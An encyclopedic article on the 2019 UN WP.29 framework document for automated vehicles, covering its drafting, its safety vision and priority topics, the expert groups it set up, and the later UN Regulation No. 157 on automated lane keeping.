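# The 2019 UN Framework Document on Automated/Autonomous Vehicles

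## Who writes the world's vehicle rules, and how the document was agreed

The Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2019/34) is a short United Nations policy text on self-driving vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body usually called WP.29, adopted it in June 2019 on a proposal from China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. The text states how safe such a vehicle must be, lists the safety topics that need common rules, and gives expert groups tasks and deadlines. WP.29 adopted its first binding rules on automated driving a year later. In June 2026, it approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

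### WP.29 and the groups beneath it

WP.29 is the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicle construction, from brakes and lamps to exhaust emissions. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News) counts 56 UNECE member states in Europe, North America and Asia. Countries from other regions also take part in WP.29. The forum has existed since 1952 and meets three times a year, and carmakers and technology companies attend alongside the governments, as The Star (2024) noted in a report on the forum's June session.

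Most of the work happens in groups below WP.29. It has six permanent working parties, each with its own specialism, according to the IET's *UN's autonomous vehicle regulations advancing at a high speed*. One of them, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), dates from 2018. Another, GRSP, deals with passive safety, meaning the protection of people in a crash. The working parties set up informal working groups, in which experts from governments and industry draft the texts. A draft goes from the informal group to GRVA, which amends it and passes it to WP.29. Automation involves several working parties, so a steering committee, AC.2, coordinates the work between them.

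### Two treaties

WP.29's technical rules gain legal force through international agreements, and two of these matter for automated driving.

The 1958 Agreement rests on type approval. A manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or part to the approval authority of one country. The authority carries out the required checks and declares that the type conforms to a given UN Regulation, and the manufacturer then certifies that every unit it sells is identical to the approved type. Under Article 3 of the Agreement (United Nations, 2016), every other party applying the same UN Regulation must accept that approval without requiring further testing, documentation or marking. Parties choose which UN Regulations to apply and may keep their own national rules, so long as they accept UN approvals as an alternative. A new UN Regulation passes unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months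 of notification.

The 1958 Agreement began as a European arrangement. A 1995 revision opened it to countries such as Japan, South Africa and Australia, as the carmakers' world association OICA explains in *The 58 Agreement* (2015). The United Nations treaty register now lists 60 parties, but the United States is not among them. American manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the standard without a prior check by any authority, and the government may later test samples from the market. The Agreement recognises this kind of self-certification, but a party that applies a UN Regulation must still accept approvals from foreign authorities, which is awkward for a country that issues no approvals itself.

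The 1998 Agreement (UNECE, *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*) provides a way round this. Its parties write UN Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), which set common technical requirements and test methods but do not require mutual recognition of approvals. Countries with type approval and those with self-certification can both use them. An Executive Committee of all the parties, AC.3, establishes each GTR by consensus, so one objection can stop it. A government that votes in favour must then submit the text to its own rule-making process and seek a quick decision. It does not have to adopt the text, and the preamble recognises each government's right to judge whether a GTR suits its needs.

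The United Nations register lists 40 parties to the 1998 Agreement, including all four sponsors of the framework document. Only two of the four belong to the 1958 Agreement.

| Sponsor | Party to the 1958 Agreement | Party to the 1998 Agreement (date of ratification or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes (July 1999) |
| Japan | Yes | Yes (August 1999) |
| European Union | Yes | Yes (February 2000) |
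| China | No | Yes (October 2000) |

This split probably explains why the sponsors chose a text that was not tied to either treaty. A UN Regulation would not have covered China and the United States. A GTR would have given the European Union and Japan no mutual recognition of approvals, and any one party could have blocked it. In WP.29 itself, all four could agree on aims and a work programme first and decide the legal form later. Later work is consistent with this explanation, since GRVA's chair presented guidelines from two groups working under the framework document in March 2022 as suitable for the parties to both agreements, according to the session reports that accompany UNECE's *Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019).

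### Levels of automation

The framework document covers vehicles "of levels 3 and higher" on a scale from SAE International, an engineers' standards body. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking. A level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road throughout. From level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task while it is engaged, and is called an automated driving system (ADS). At level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system needs no human fallback within the conditions it was designed for, and a level 5 system can drive wherever a human could. Intelligent Transport's article *UN publishes framework for autonomous vehicles with safety at core* (2019) blurred the boundary between levels 2 and 3 by saying that the document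 covered systems that drive under the driver's "partial supervision". On the SAE scale, the driver has to supervise constantly only at level 2 and below.

### From a list of priorities to a draft

The framework document began as one of the priorities in UNECE's *Priority topics for automated and connected vehicles* (2018; ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2019/2). The chair of GRVA, a British official, had presented an earlier version of that paper to WP.29 in November 2018 to set out the areas where GRVA should concentrate. He based it on a joint paper by Japan and the European Union and on a consultation of the other delegations. He said that cybersecurity and automated steering were already well advanced, while discussion continued on what automated vehicles should be able to do and how to assess them. The representative of the Netherlands remarked that the paper dealt with GRVA's activities and offered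 no general framework. WP.29's chair replied that it reached beyond GRVA. China and OICA submitted their own proposals that month, according to the document lists of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

GRVA took up the list at its session of 28 January to 1 February 2019, where delegates differed over what a framework document was for. Japan's expert wanted it to build on existing national and regional guidelines and give an overview of GRVA's task. UNECE's *Comparison table of ADS Guidelines* (2019), from early January, already set out the guidance of the United States, Canada, Japan, the European Union, Australia and China side by side. Some delegates had in mind a compilation of this kind, while others wanted a text that would also direct future work. The session report calls these "minor variations" in understanding, which understates the difference. A text that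 directed future work could give the expert groups tasks and dates, whereas a compilation would have left them to carry on as before.

China and Japan jointly submitted *Preliminary suggestions for the framework document on automated/autonomous driving* (2019) at the same session. GRVA agreed that the work was strategic but did not settle its scope. It asked its secretary to arrange virtual meetings of the governments before March.

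Germany, the European Commission and Japan each proposed a structure for GRVA that had to accommodate both the new priorities and the projects already running, according to the list of session papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2019). The chair also proposed a new group on functional requirements, meaning what an automated vehicle must be able to do. The secretariat combined the contributions into a table that matched priorities to groups, and GRVA accepted it as a basis for further talks.

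After this session, on 5 March 2019, the United States submitted a proposal for principles on automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, and brought a version to WP.29 the following week as the *Automated vehicles principles document* (2019).

### The merger of March 2019

When WP.29 met from 11 to 15 March, it had two papers before it, reflecting the winter's disagreement over whether to compile principles or direct work. The American paper proposed principles for assessing the performance of automated vehicles. The other was titled "Deliverables, timeline and working arrangements on priorities for automated and connected vehicles". AC.2 reviewed both, the chairs of the working parties discussed them, and Japan offered to merge them. The secretariat prepared the combined text during the session, and it appeared on 14 March as UNECE's *Proposal for a framework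 document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). It both compiled principles and directed work, so WP.29 did not have to choose between them. Japan's representative credited the contributions of the European Union and the United States.

The document raised a practical problem because several GRVA groups were already in the middle of drafting. The representatives of Sweden, the United States and two industry associations, AAPC for American carmakers and CLEPA for European parts suppliers, asked how the document would incorporate this work. The British representative, who had helped to prepare the text, answered that it contained so little detail because it set a strategic vision for WP.29 and was not meant to interfere with how GRVA organised its work plan. The European Union's representative said that the ongoing activities would come under the priorities in the document's table. These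 answers are hard to reconcile, because if the existing projects belonged in the table, then the table was already part of GRVA's work plan.

WP.29 agreed to the general approach and told GRVA to use the document's issues, topics and deliverables "as guidance" in structuring its work. It also adopted the priorities paper, which GRVA's chair had asked it to delay until delegates had reviewed the merged text. That paper's amended entry for the framework document still described the task as developing "principles and guidelines".

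### Adoption and revisions

The secretariat issued the merged text as a formal draft on 15 April 2019. Reactions over the next weeks mostly concerned its table of work, Table 1. In May the American expert in GRSP complained that the draft mainly covered GRVA's tasks and left out crashworthiness, although passengers in a self-driving car might lie down or sit sideways. He also insisted that WP.29 and AC.3, not GRVA, managed vehicle automation. The remark shows how much the United States cared about keeping the subject at a level where parties to the 1998 Agreement had a say.

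GRVA held a special session on 3 and 4 June to draft mandates for its expert groups. Germany's expert called the proposed deadlines ambitious and offered draft mandates with looser deadlines. OICA wanted assurance that the groups would complete their current projects. The European Commission, Japan and the United States pressed GRVA to base the mandates on Table 1, and it agreed. GRVA treated work on the items in the table as already under way, subject to WP.29's endorsement later that month.

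At the WP.29 session of 24 to 28 June, Japan's representative presented the final changes on behalf of the four sponsors, in *Proposal to amend the draft AV Framework Document* (2019). Apart from editorial corrections, the only change was a restructured Table 1, which showed current activities, expected future activities and the safety principles each related to. The new layout answered the questions raised in March more fully than the British or European reply had, because the programme now visibly included current projects.

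The Republic of Korea submitted further amendments in *Proposal for amendments to framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). Sweden's representative asked for Table 1 to cover vehicle inspection, which the draft already listed as a safety topic, and CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies, supported him. WP.29 adopted the text with the sponsors' amendments, and its recorded decision mentions no others. In March 2020, the American co-chair of the group on functional requirements listed vehicle maintenance and inspection among the elements of the framework document that had not yet been assigned to any group, along with crashworthiness, consumer education and the vehicle's behaviour after a crash.

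WP.29 asked the secretariat to issue the adopted text as a reference document, which became Revision 1. In November 2019 the United States used *Proposal for a corrigendum to the Framework Document on automated vehicles* (2019) to point out a printing error, and WP.29 asked for a corrected version, which became Revision 2. It is dated 31 December 2019 and again lists the four sponsors as its authors. Later changes to Table 1 were based on Revision 2.

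### Legal status

The framework document's stated primary purpose, reproduced in a CLEPA notice to the industry, is to guide WP.29's working parties by identifying principles for the safety and security of automated vehicles. It is neither a UN Regulation nor a GTR. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, wrote in his slides that the document "guides WP.29's groups" and serves to manage their programme (Guichard, 2020). When GRVA discussed an update in January 2026, its secretary again described it as guidance to WP.29's subsidiary bodies, with an annex that defines the programme of activities.

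The Framework Document therefore does not bind manufacturers or require governments to change their laws, and approval authorities cannot refuse a vehicle for failing to meet it. Its safety principles can bind carmakers only after an expert group has turned them into technical requirements and governments have adopted those requirements in a UN Regulation or national law, with or without a GTR as the model.

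## What the document says and how it divided the work

### The safety vision

The opening passages of the framework document, which CLEPA reproduces, say that self-driving vehicles "will fail" if they confuse their users, disrupt traffic or perform poorly. WP.29 wanted a common safety standard to avoid that outcome. Under this standard, usually called the safety vision, a self-driving vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". This means that, while driving itself, the vehicle must not cause traffic accidents "resulting in injury or death" that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

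An accident breaches the standard only if it is both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 40 km/h along a street lined with parked cars, inside its operational design domain (ODD, the conditions it was built for), and a child runs out from between two of them. This is reasonably foreseeable, so the manufacturer has to plan for it. If a child instead fell from a balcony into the lane, a collision would not breach the standard even if the car had room to brake, because nobody would expect the fall.

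Whether the car could have prevented the collision with the running child depends on how far ahead the child appears. Assuming hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), the automated car needs about 14 metres to stop with a reaction time of half a second, and a human driver needs about 25 metres with a reaction time of one and a half seconds. If the child appears 20 metres ahead, only the automated car can stop in time. The text does not specify which of them sets the standard, so the collision could be read as either preventable or unavoidable. If the child appears 6 metres ahead, neither can stop, but the automated car would have stopped in 5 metres if it had already slowed to 20 km/h beside the parked cars. The text also does not specify whether that earlier choice of speed counts.

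"Foreseeable" is similarly unclear, because the text does not specify whose foresight matters. An engineer with a crash database can foresee much more than an ordinary driver.

The rest of the sentence narrows the standard further. On a literal reading, it excludes a crash just after the driver has taken over, because the system is no longer driving. It also excludes a scraped wing mirror, because nobody is hurt. A European Commission text with almost the same wording rules out any foreseeable and preventable accident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, keeps the limit to injuries in its guidance on level 4 vehicles but reads it broadly. Passengers who fall over when the vehicle brakes sharply count as victims, as do those hurt when it crashes without hitting anyone else.

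The two halves of the safety vision are also not fully consistent. Risk usually means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and a ban on "non-tolerable" risk implies that some risk is tolerable. The explanation that follows is about individual accidents, and it rules out every accident of the kind it describes. Neither half includes a number, such as a maximum rate of injuries per kilometre, or a comparison with human drivers, so an approval authority could not have tested a car against the vision.

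That task fell largely to VMAD, the expert group on validation methods. Guichard's *Status report on WP.29 activities related to Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020) listed "Foreseeable/Preventable" traffic scenarios under the group's work. The first binding rules later set a numerical test for one situation, a car cutting in on a motorway. VMAD also planned a broader catalogue of scenarios. According to DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a French government report, the catalogue was to go beyond situations that a system could reasonably foresee and avoid. This makes sense because a car that cannot avoid hitting the child at 6 metres can still slow down before impact.

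### The nine priority topics

The document lists thirteen topics, lettered (a) to (m), below the safety vision. In its September 2019 press release, which ajibsa (2020) reposted, UNECE presented the first nine as priorities and said that rules on them should be performance-based and technology-neutral as far as possible. Such a rule might require a car to stop for a pedestrian in the dark but let the manufacturer choose between cameras, radar and laser sensors.

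**System safety** states the vision as a general duty. A vehicle that is driving itself should pose no unreasonable risk to the people in or around it and should obey traffic rules.

**Failsafe response** requires the vehicle to detect when something breaks or when it reaches the limits of its ODD, for instance because of fog. It must then bring itself to a safe state, usually a stop, through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

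**Human-machine interface** (HMI) covers the exchange of information between the system and the person in the driving seat. It matters most at level 3, where the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. The system must then check whether the driver is fit to respond, so MLIT's *自動運転のフレームワークドキュメント及び国際基準検討体制* (2019), a one-page summary of the framework document, labels the topic "HMI, driver monitoring".

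**Object and event detection and response** (OEDR) is the ability to detect what is on and around the road and respond suitably. A vehicle must be able to do this for anything that could reasonably be expected within its ODD. A motorway system therefore has to handle lorries and debris, but perhaps not a market stall.

The ODD is a separate topic. Several other duties depend on it, because a manufacturer that declares a narrow domain has fewer situations to deal with. Such a declaration might resemble the one in the European Commission text, where the manufacturer tells the approval authority where and when the system can drive, beginning with road conditions. WP.29 had not agreed on the term. OFweek's *自动驾驶安全框架开发进展汇总介绍* (2021), a Chinese trade article, lists "Operational Design Domain (ODD/OD)" in square brackets, the usual UN mark for unsettled wording.

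**Validation for system safety** is addressed to the manufacturer and has the most detailed wording of the items that OFweek and DGITM reproduce. The manufacturer should demonstrate "a robust design and validation process" based on systems engineering, according to the text quoted in *Systems engineering is state of the art for ADAS* (2019), a blog post by the software vendor LieberLieber. The process must include a hazard analysis and a risk assessment covering the driving system, its OEDR, the whole vehicle and, where appropriate, the wider transport system. The manufacturer also has to show how the vehicle behaves in normal driving, how well it avoids crashes and how well its fallback works. It may combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Since nobody can stage every situation on a test track, much of the evidence has to come from how the manufacturer designed and checked the system.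 An authority must therefore judge the quality of a company's process, which is harder than measuring a braking distance.

On **cybersecurity**, the wording in OFweek refers to established best practice for protecting vehicles against attack. Manufacturers should show how they built security into the driving system, including their design choices, later changes, analyses and tests, and keep these records traceable under version control. They should also ensure that **software updates** are made safely and when needed, and can be used for repairs and modifications after sale.

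The ninth topic covers two recorders, the **event data recorder** (EDR) and the **data storage system for automated driving** (DSSAD). Automated vehicles should record the state of the system and any malfunction, degradation or failure, in a form that lets investigators establish what caused a crash and what the system and driver were doing. An EDR stores data from the seconds around a crash and is useful in any car. A DSSAD records whether the driver or the system was in control. Guichard listed its purposes as research, monitoring, liability and legal responsibility.

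### The four further topics

The remaining topics are vehicle maintenance and inspection, consumer education and training, crashworthiness and compatibility, and the vehicle's behaviour after a crash.

On maintenance, the wording in OFweek again concerns vehicles already in use, which inspection and similar measures should keep safe. The text also encourages manufacturers to supply documents that help workshops repair an automated vehicle after a crash. These should identify the equipment and procedures needed to make the vehicle safe to drive again. For example, a garage that replaces a bumper may need to realign the sensor behind it.

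Consumer education covers what buyers and users need to learn about a car that drives differently from their previous one. Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a collision, and compatibility is how it and the other vehicle affect each other. Post-crash behaviour is how the vehicle reaches a safe state after hitting something, when there may be no driver to switch off the power or call for help.

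### Four groups, two of them new

WP.29 divided the priority topics among four expert groups, only two of which were new. MLIT identified the new ones as the groups on functional requirements and on data recorders. The validation group (VMAD) and the cybersecurity task force were already in the chart in MLIT's *自動運転車の国際基準作りに向けた優先検討項目リスト* (March 2019), and GlobalAutoRegs lists a question-and-answer paper on VMAD's activities dated 17 January 2019. UNECE's press release called all four groups new, as did GRVA's secretary when describing them to another working party in October 2019.

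| Group | Origin | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements (FRAV) | New in June 2019 | Chen Chunmei (China), Richard Damm (Germany), Ezana Wondimneh (United States) |
| Validation methods (VMAD) | Existing group with a new mandate | Takao Onoda (Japan), Peter Striekwold (Netherlands), Ibrahima Sow (Canada) |
| Cybersecurity and software updates | Existing task force | Tetsuya Niikuni (Japan), Darren Handley (United Kingdom), Mary Versailles (United States) |
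| EDR/DSSAD | New in June 2019 | Tetsuya Niikuni (Japan), Tim Guiting (Netherlands), Jane Doherty (United States) |

Each group had one leader from Asia, one from Europe and one from North America, in line with GRVA's wish for global representation. VMAD had only Japanese and Dutch chairs until Canada joined them. Japan and the United States each co-led three groups, and China co-led one, FRAV, which had the broadest subject. FRAV's secretary, John Creamer, came from AAPC, the American carmakers' association (Chen, 2021, *IWG on FRAV*). The EDR/DSSAD group reported to two working parties because GRSG, which deals with general vehicle safety, was responsible for event data recorders and GRVA was responsible for the DSSAD.

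Table 1 of the framework document linked these groups to topics and deliverables. Guichard summarised the programme in March 2020 but gave few of its dates. MLIT gave the date for lane keeping, which was the task of an older group on automatically commanded steering functions (ACSF).

| Topics | Group | Deliverable | Deadline, or progress by March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety, failsafe response, HMI, OEDR (requirements) | FRAV | Common functional requirements based on national and regional guidelines | First paper issued 9 March 2020 |
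| OEDR (assessment), validation | VMAD | Review of existing and upcoming test methods, and a proposed way forward | No date in Guichard's summary |
| Cybersecurity, software updates | Cybersecurity and software updates | Requirements on both subjects | Completion planned for March 2020 |
| EDR and DSSAD | EDR/DSSAD | DSSAD for lane-keeping systems of levels 3 and 4, and work on both recorders | Lane-keeping part in progress |
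| Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | ACSF | Draft regulation | March 2020 |

The working groups on functional requirements (FRAV) and validation methods (VMAD) shared responsibility for object and event detection and response (OEDR). FRAV was to define what a vehicle must detect and how it must respond, and VMAD was to define how to test this. The division was workable, but it made the groups depend on each other, since VMAD needed requirements to test against and FRAV's requirements would be of little use if nobody could test them. The two groups held their early meetings back to back.

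GRSG noted in October 2019 that FRAV would handle HMI and the question of what else a driver may do while the system drives, but that driver monitoring was still with ACSF, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). Guichard's summary did not list the ODD under any group, but in practice FRAV took up the task of defining it.

### The argument over mandates

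After three virtual meetings with the governments, GRVA's chair brought a single draft to the special session of June 2019. It covered the mandates of all four groups so that delegates could see where tasks overlapped. Germany's drafts dealt with each new group separately and set looser deadlines. Spain suggested merging the two approaches.

The question of dates reflected a disagreement over how to divide up automated driving. The European Commission's expert, who supported Table 1, suggested working in phases, for example motorways first, then cities, then the roads between them. He thought GRVA could define short-term results and leave the medium term open. According to UNECE's session report, OICA, the carmakers' association, preferred to proceed by function and by use case, meaning a particular vehicle doing a particular job, such as a lorry on a motorway. OICA's expert cited the work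 on lane keeping as a warning because it put passenger cars ahead of heavy vehicles, an order he said the industry would not accept in the longer term.

Organising rules by use case suits carmakers, who sell particular products, because it lets them see what they need to build for approval. But a regulator who works this way needs a new set of rules for each use case, and may answer the same question differently in each. GRVA favoured common requirements by choosing Table 1 as the basis, but it also protected the most advanced use case. It agreed that FRAV should leave ACSF's objectives alone and arrange its meetings so that ACSF's leaders could finish their work. OICA's complaint about lorries persisted, and Guichard reported in March 2020 that the industry still wanted clarity for heavy-duty vehicles.

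The International Telecommunication Union's expert warned that delay on positioning, data storage, driver monitoring and requests to take over would be costly, because all four could require expensive hardware.

GRVA wrote three mandates during the session, for FRAV, VMAD and EDR/DSSAD. Spain and the United States asked for references to existing standards and guidelines, which GRVA added to the text that became the template. GRVA deferred the cybersecurity task force's mandate because WP.29 had extended it by a year in March. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA highlights of the 178th (June 2019) session of WP.29* (2019) records that WP.29 adopted the three mandates later in June.

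### FRAV's criticisms of the wording

FRAV had held two full meetings with more than 100 experts by the time it reported to GRVA in February 2020 and to WP.29 in March. Its paper, *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2020), suggested improvements to the framework document but did not propose legal requirements.

FRAV discouraged the word "autonomous" as misleading, although it appeared in both the framework document's title and the group's own name. Guichard's slides from the same month already quoted the safety vision without it. FRAV also preferred "minimal" to "minimum" risk manoeuvre, because the right manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available at the time. "Minimum" suggests a fixed lowest level of risk that a vehicle can always reach. A car with a failing sensor may have to either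 stop in its lane or cross traffic to reach the hard shoulder, and both carry some risk.

The choice between "operational design domain" and "operational domain" remained open. When the British representative asked about it in March, the American co-chair answered that FRAV would discuss the ODD in detail at its next session. China had meanwhile proposed a third term, "operational design conditions", arguing that the ODD ignored the driver's state. This objection is stronger than the one about "minimum". A level 3 system may be on a suitable road in good weather and still be unsafe to use because the person who must take over is asleep. If the ODD covers only the surroundings, the car is still within its domain, and the rules need another way to stop the system from driving.

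FRAV also found the safety vision too narrow. It said that automated vehicles should fit in with a safe and smooth flow of traffic, and that property damage deserved attention as well as injury and death. A car that stops for every plastic bag, for example, might injure nobody but still disrupt the traffic behind it. The group had also come across vehicle designs that fitted none of the categories in Special Resolution No. 1, one of the UN texts that define vehicle types. Finland's representative recalled a similar discussion in GRSG about automated shuttles.

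### Topics without a group

The four further topics still had no group in March 2020, although FRAV's American co-chair considered them relevant to functional safety. The lack of a group for vehicle inspection is slightly puzzling, because when Sweden's expert asked in June 2019 who was working on the roadworthiness of automated vehicles, GRVA replied that this was essentially a task for ACSF. Either ACSF's work covered only part of the topic or nobody had carried the answer over into the new programme.

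Crashworthiness received the most attention, because the United States kept raising it in GRSP, the working party on passive safety. In May 2019 the American expert brought up passengers who lie down or sit sideways, which matters because designers of seat belts and airbags generally assume an upright occupant facing forward. Germany's expert agreed, asked for a list of detailed subjects as soon as possible, and added that computer simulations used in this field would need validation. GRSP postponed the matter until December to hear first from WP.29 and AC.3, the executive committee of the 1998 Agreement.

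The omission is harder to defend given the document's safety vision. A system that fully meets that vision may still be in crashes that nobody could foresee or prevent, and occupants in those crashes depend on the vehicle's structure and restraints.

In December 2019 the American expert repeated that crashworthiness remained relevant and that GRSP would have to implement this part of the framework document through its own work. Germany promised a paper for May 2020 on passive safety priorities. At the July 2020 session, according to UNECE, the German expert said the paper still needed to be developed. GRSP agreed to return to the subject once Germany, OICA and others had drafted a proposal.

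## The first binding rules: lane keeping, cybersecurity and software updates

In June 2020, a year after adopting the framework document, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), No. 155 on cybersecurity and No. 156 on software updates. All three come under the 1958 Agreement, which China and the United States have not joined. UNECE called No. 157 the first binding international regulation on level 3 automation, according to Inquirer Technology's *Countries agree on regulations for automated driving*.

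### Lane keeping in a traffic jam

An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (United Nations, 2021) covered only passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this usually limited the system to motorway traffic jams.

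Most of the framework document's priority topics reappear as chapters of the regulation, some under the same names.

| Topic in the framework document | Main requirement in No. 157 |
|---|---|
| System safety | Handle every situation, including failures, without unreasonable risk, and obey local traffic rules |
| Failsafe response | Ask the driver to take over, and stop the vehicle if the driver does not |
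| HMI | Monitor the driver and give clear warnings |
| OEDR | Detect objects at least 46 metres ahead and across the lanes on either side |
| ODD | No separate chapter; the regulation limits road type and speed, and the manufacturer declares further conditions |
| Validation | An audit of the manufacturer's safety evidence, plus driving tests |
| Cybersecurity and software updates | Comply with Nos. 155 and 156 |
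| Data recorders | Carry a working DSSAD |

The general safety duty closely follows the document's safety vision. The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The vision covers only accidents that injure or kill someone, while this rule also covers minor collisions, such as one that scrapes a wing mirror. The system must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, even if someone else is at fault.

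Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand") if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also monitors signs of alertness, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, followed by a transition demand if the driver has not reacted after 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep should therefore receive a transition demand within about 45 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h covers 750 metres.

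Whether the system can be switched on depends on the driver's availability as well as the type of road and the weather. This largely deals with China's objection that the ODD ignored the driver's state.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the transition demand must come early enough for the vehicle to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The vehicle immediately stops any film or game on its own screens and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the vehicle begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, it stops from 60 km/h in about four seconds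 and 35 metres.

The regulation calls this a "minimum" risk manoeuvre, a term FRAV had advised against. But the 2023 text comes close to FRAV's view in substance, because it requires the vehicle to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances.

The DSSAD records each time the ALKS switches on or off, issues a transition demand, or starts an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. It also records detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and, where relevant, a reason, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at the time. The driver cannot activate the ALKS if the DSSAD is not working. Guichard's *A brief update on activities regarding automated and connected vehicles* points out that the regulation does not set a minimum storage period. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote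 equates 2,500 entries with six months of use.

No. 157 also touches on three of the four topics that the framework document did not assign to a group. The original text included a rule on post-crash behaviour, requiring the car to stop after a detectable collision. Manufacturers must have a process for keeping the system safe throughout its life, and they must state on the 2023 application form what they tell users. The regulation does not cover the fourth topic, how well the vehicle protects its occupants in a crash.

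### Lorries, buses and 130 km/h

The regulation at first covered only passenger cars, a limit the drafting group had accepted "in order to deliver within the given timeline", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The industry then reviewed the requirements with all passenger and goods vehicles in mind. WP.29 extended the regulation to lorries and buses in late 2021, according to Prime Mover's *UN adopts first binding regulation for level 3 autonomous trucks* (2021). Heavy vehicles must keep a longer distance from the vehicle in front, with a minimum of 40 metres at 60 km/h, compared with about 27 metres for a car.

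Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the original regulation had entered into force. GRVA sent an agreed text to WP.29 for a vote in June 2022, and the change took effect on 4 January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast-moving lane is dangerous. The amended text also allows ordinary lane changes, such as overtaking, but only for cars and light goods vehicles.

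A faster system must also have a longer detection range. At 130 km/h, the minimum is 150 metres, based on braking at 5 m/s². Stopping at that rate takes about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or roughly half a second, for the system to react.

The rule on pedestrians became weaker for the new speeds. Originally, the car had to avoid a pedestrian walking across its path, in a defined test situation, at any operating speed. It now has to do so only up to 60 km/h, and above that it needs strategies to reduce the risk of a collision.

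The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation. Until 1 September 2027, countries applying it must accept approvals issued under the original version before September 2023. After that, they may refuse them. WP.29 has also made smaller corrections. In March 2023, for example, it clarified which kind of abandoned lane change the DSSAD must record, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

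### When a collision is preventable

The general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions has no numerical threshold. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that showing compliance requires establishing which collisions the duty covers and then demonstrating that the system avoids them. The regulation does provide a formula for cases where a slower car cuts in.

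Suppose an automated car is driving at 60 km/h and another car moves into its lane at 24 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap between the cars divided by this difference. The automated car must avoid a crash if

TTC > relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

With a speed difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The first term covers braking at 6 m/s², during which the automated car closes 8.3 metres of the gap while slowing to the other car's speed. The second term allows 0.35 seconds for the system to detect the danger and build up braking force, which uses another 3.5 metres. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes 6 m/s² as the minimum deceleration the vehicle should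 achieve under full braking.

The test measures the gap when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The other car must hold a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the gap is 13 metres and the cars collide, the system has failed. If the gap is 10 metres, the system does not have to avoid the crash under the formula, but it must still try to reduce the harm and may not switch itself off. From that distance, with the braking and delay assumed in the formula, the automated car would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 17 km/h.

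The threshold depends only on the difference in speed, so it is the same for cars travelling at 130 and 94 km/h as for any other pair 36 km/h apart. It rises quickly as the difference grows. When the difference is 72 km/h, the critical gap is about 40 metres.

The framework document did not specify whether "preventable" meant preventable by a machine or by a human. No. 157 uses both standards. The 0.35 seconds in the cut-in formula is a machine's reaction time. In situations without a specific rule, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex includes simulated drivers as guidance on which crashes such a person could prevent, and a note that an ALKS may be able to prevent some that a human could not.

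This left most of the general standard without a test. In workshop slides from 2020, Ciuffo, who co-wrote the Mattas paper, put the cut-in formula next to FRAV's draft of the "foreseeable and preventable" standard and asked how anyone was to assess the draft.

### Criticism of the simulated drivers

Mattas and colleagues of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued that No. 157 mostly sets performance requirements for particular situations and has no overall safety target. Such requirements are easy for manufacturers to design for and for authorities to check, but meeting them is little guide to how many accidents the system will avoid compared with a human driver. Badly chosen thresholds could also do harm.

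They also criticised both the cut-in formula and the original simulated driver for ignoring defensive driving. In both, the driver does nothing until the danger is acute and then brakes hard, whereas a careful person may slow down earlier. They proposed a "fuzzy safety model" that brakes gently at first and harder as the risk grows. The amended regulation includes it as a second simulated driver and requires the system to show "anticipatory behaviour". These changes partly settle whether a vehicle should slow down before a hazard becomes critical, which the framework document had left open.

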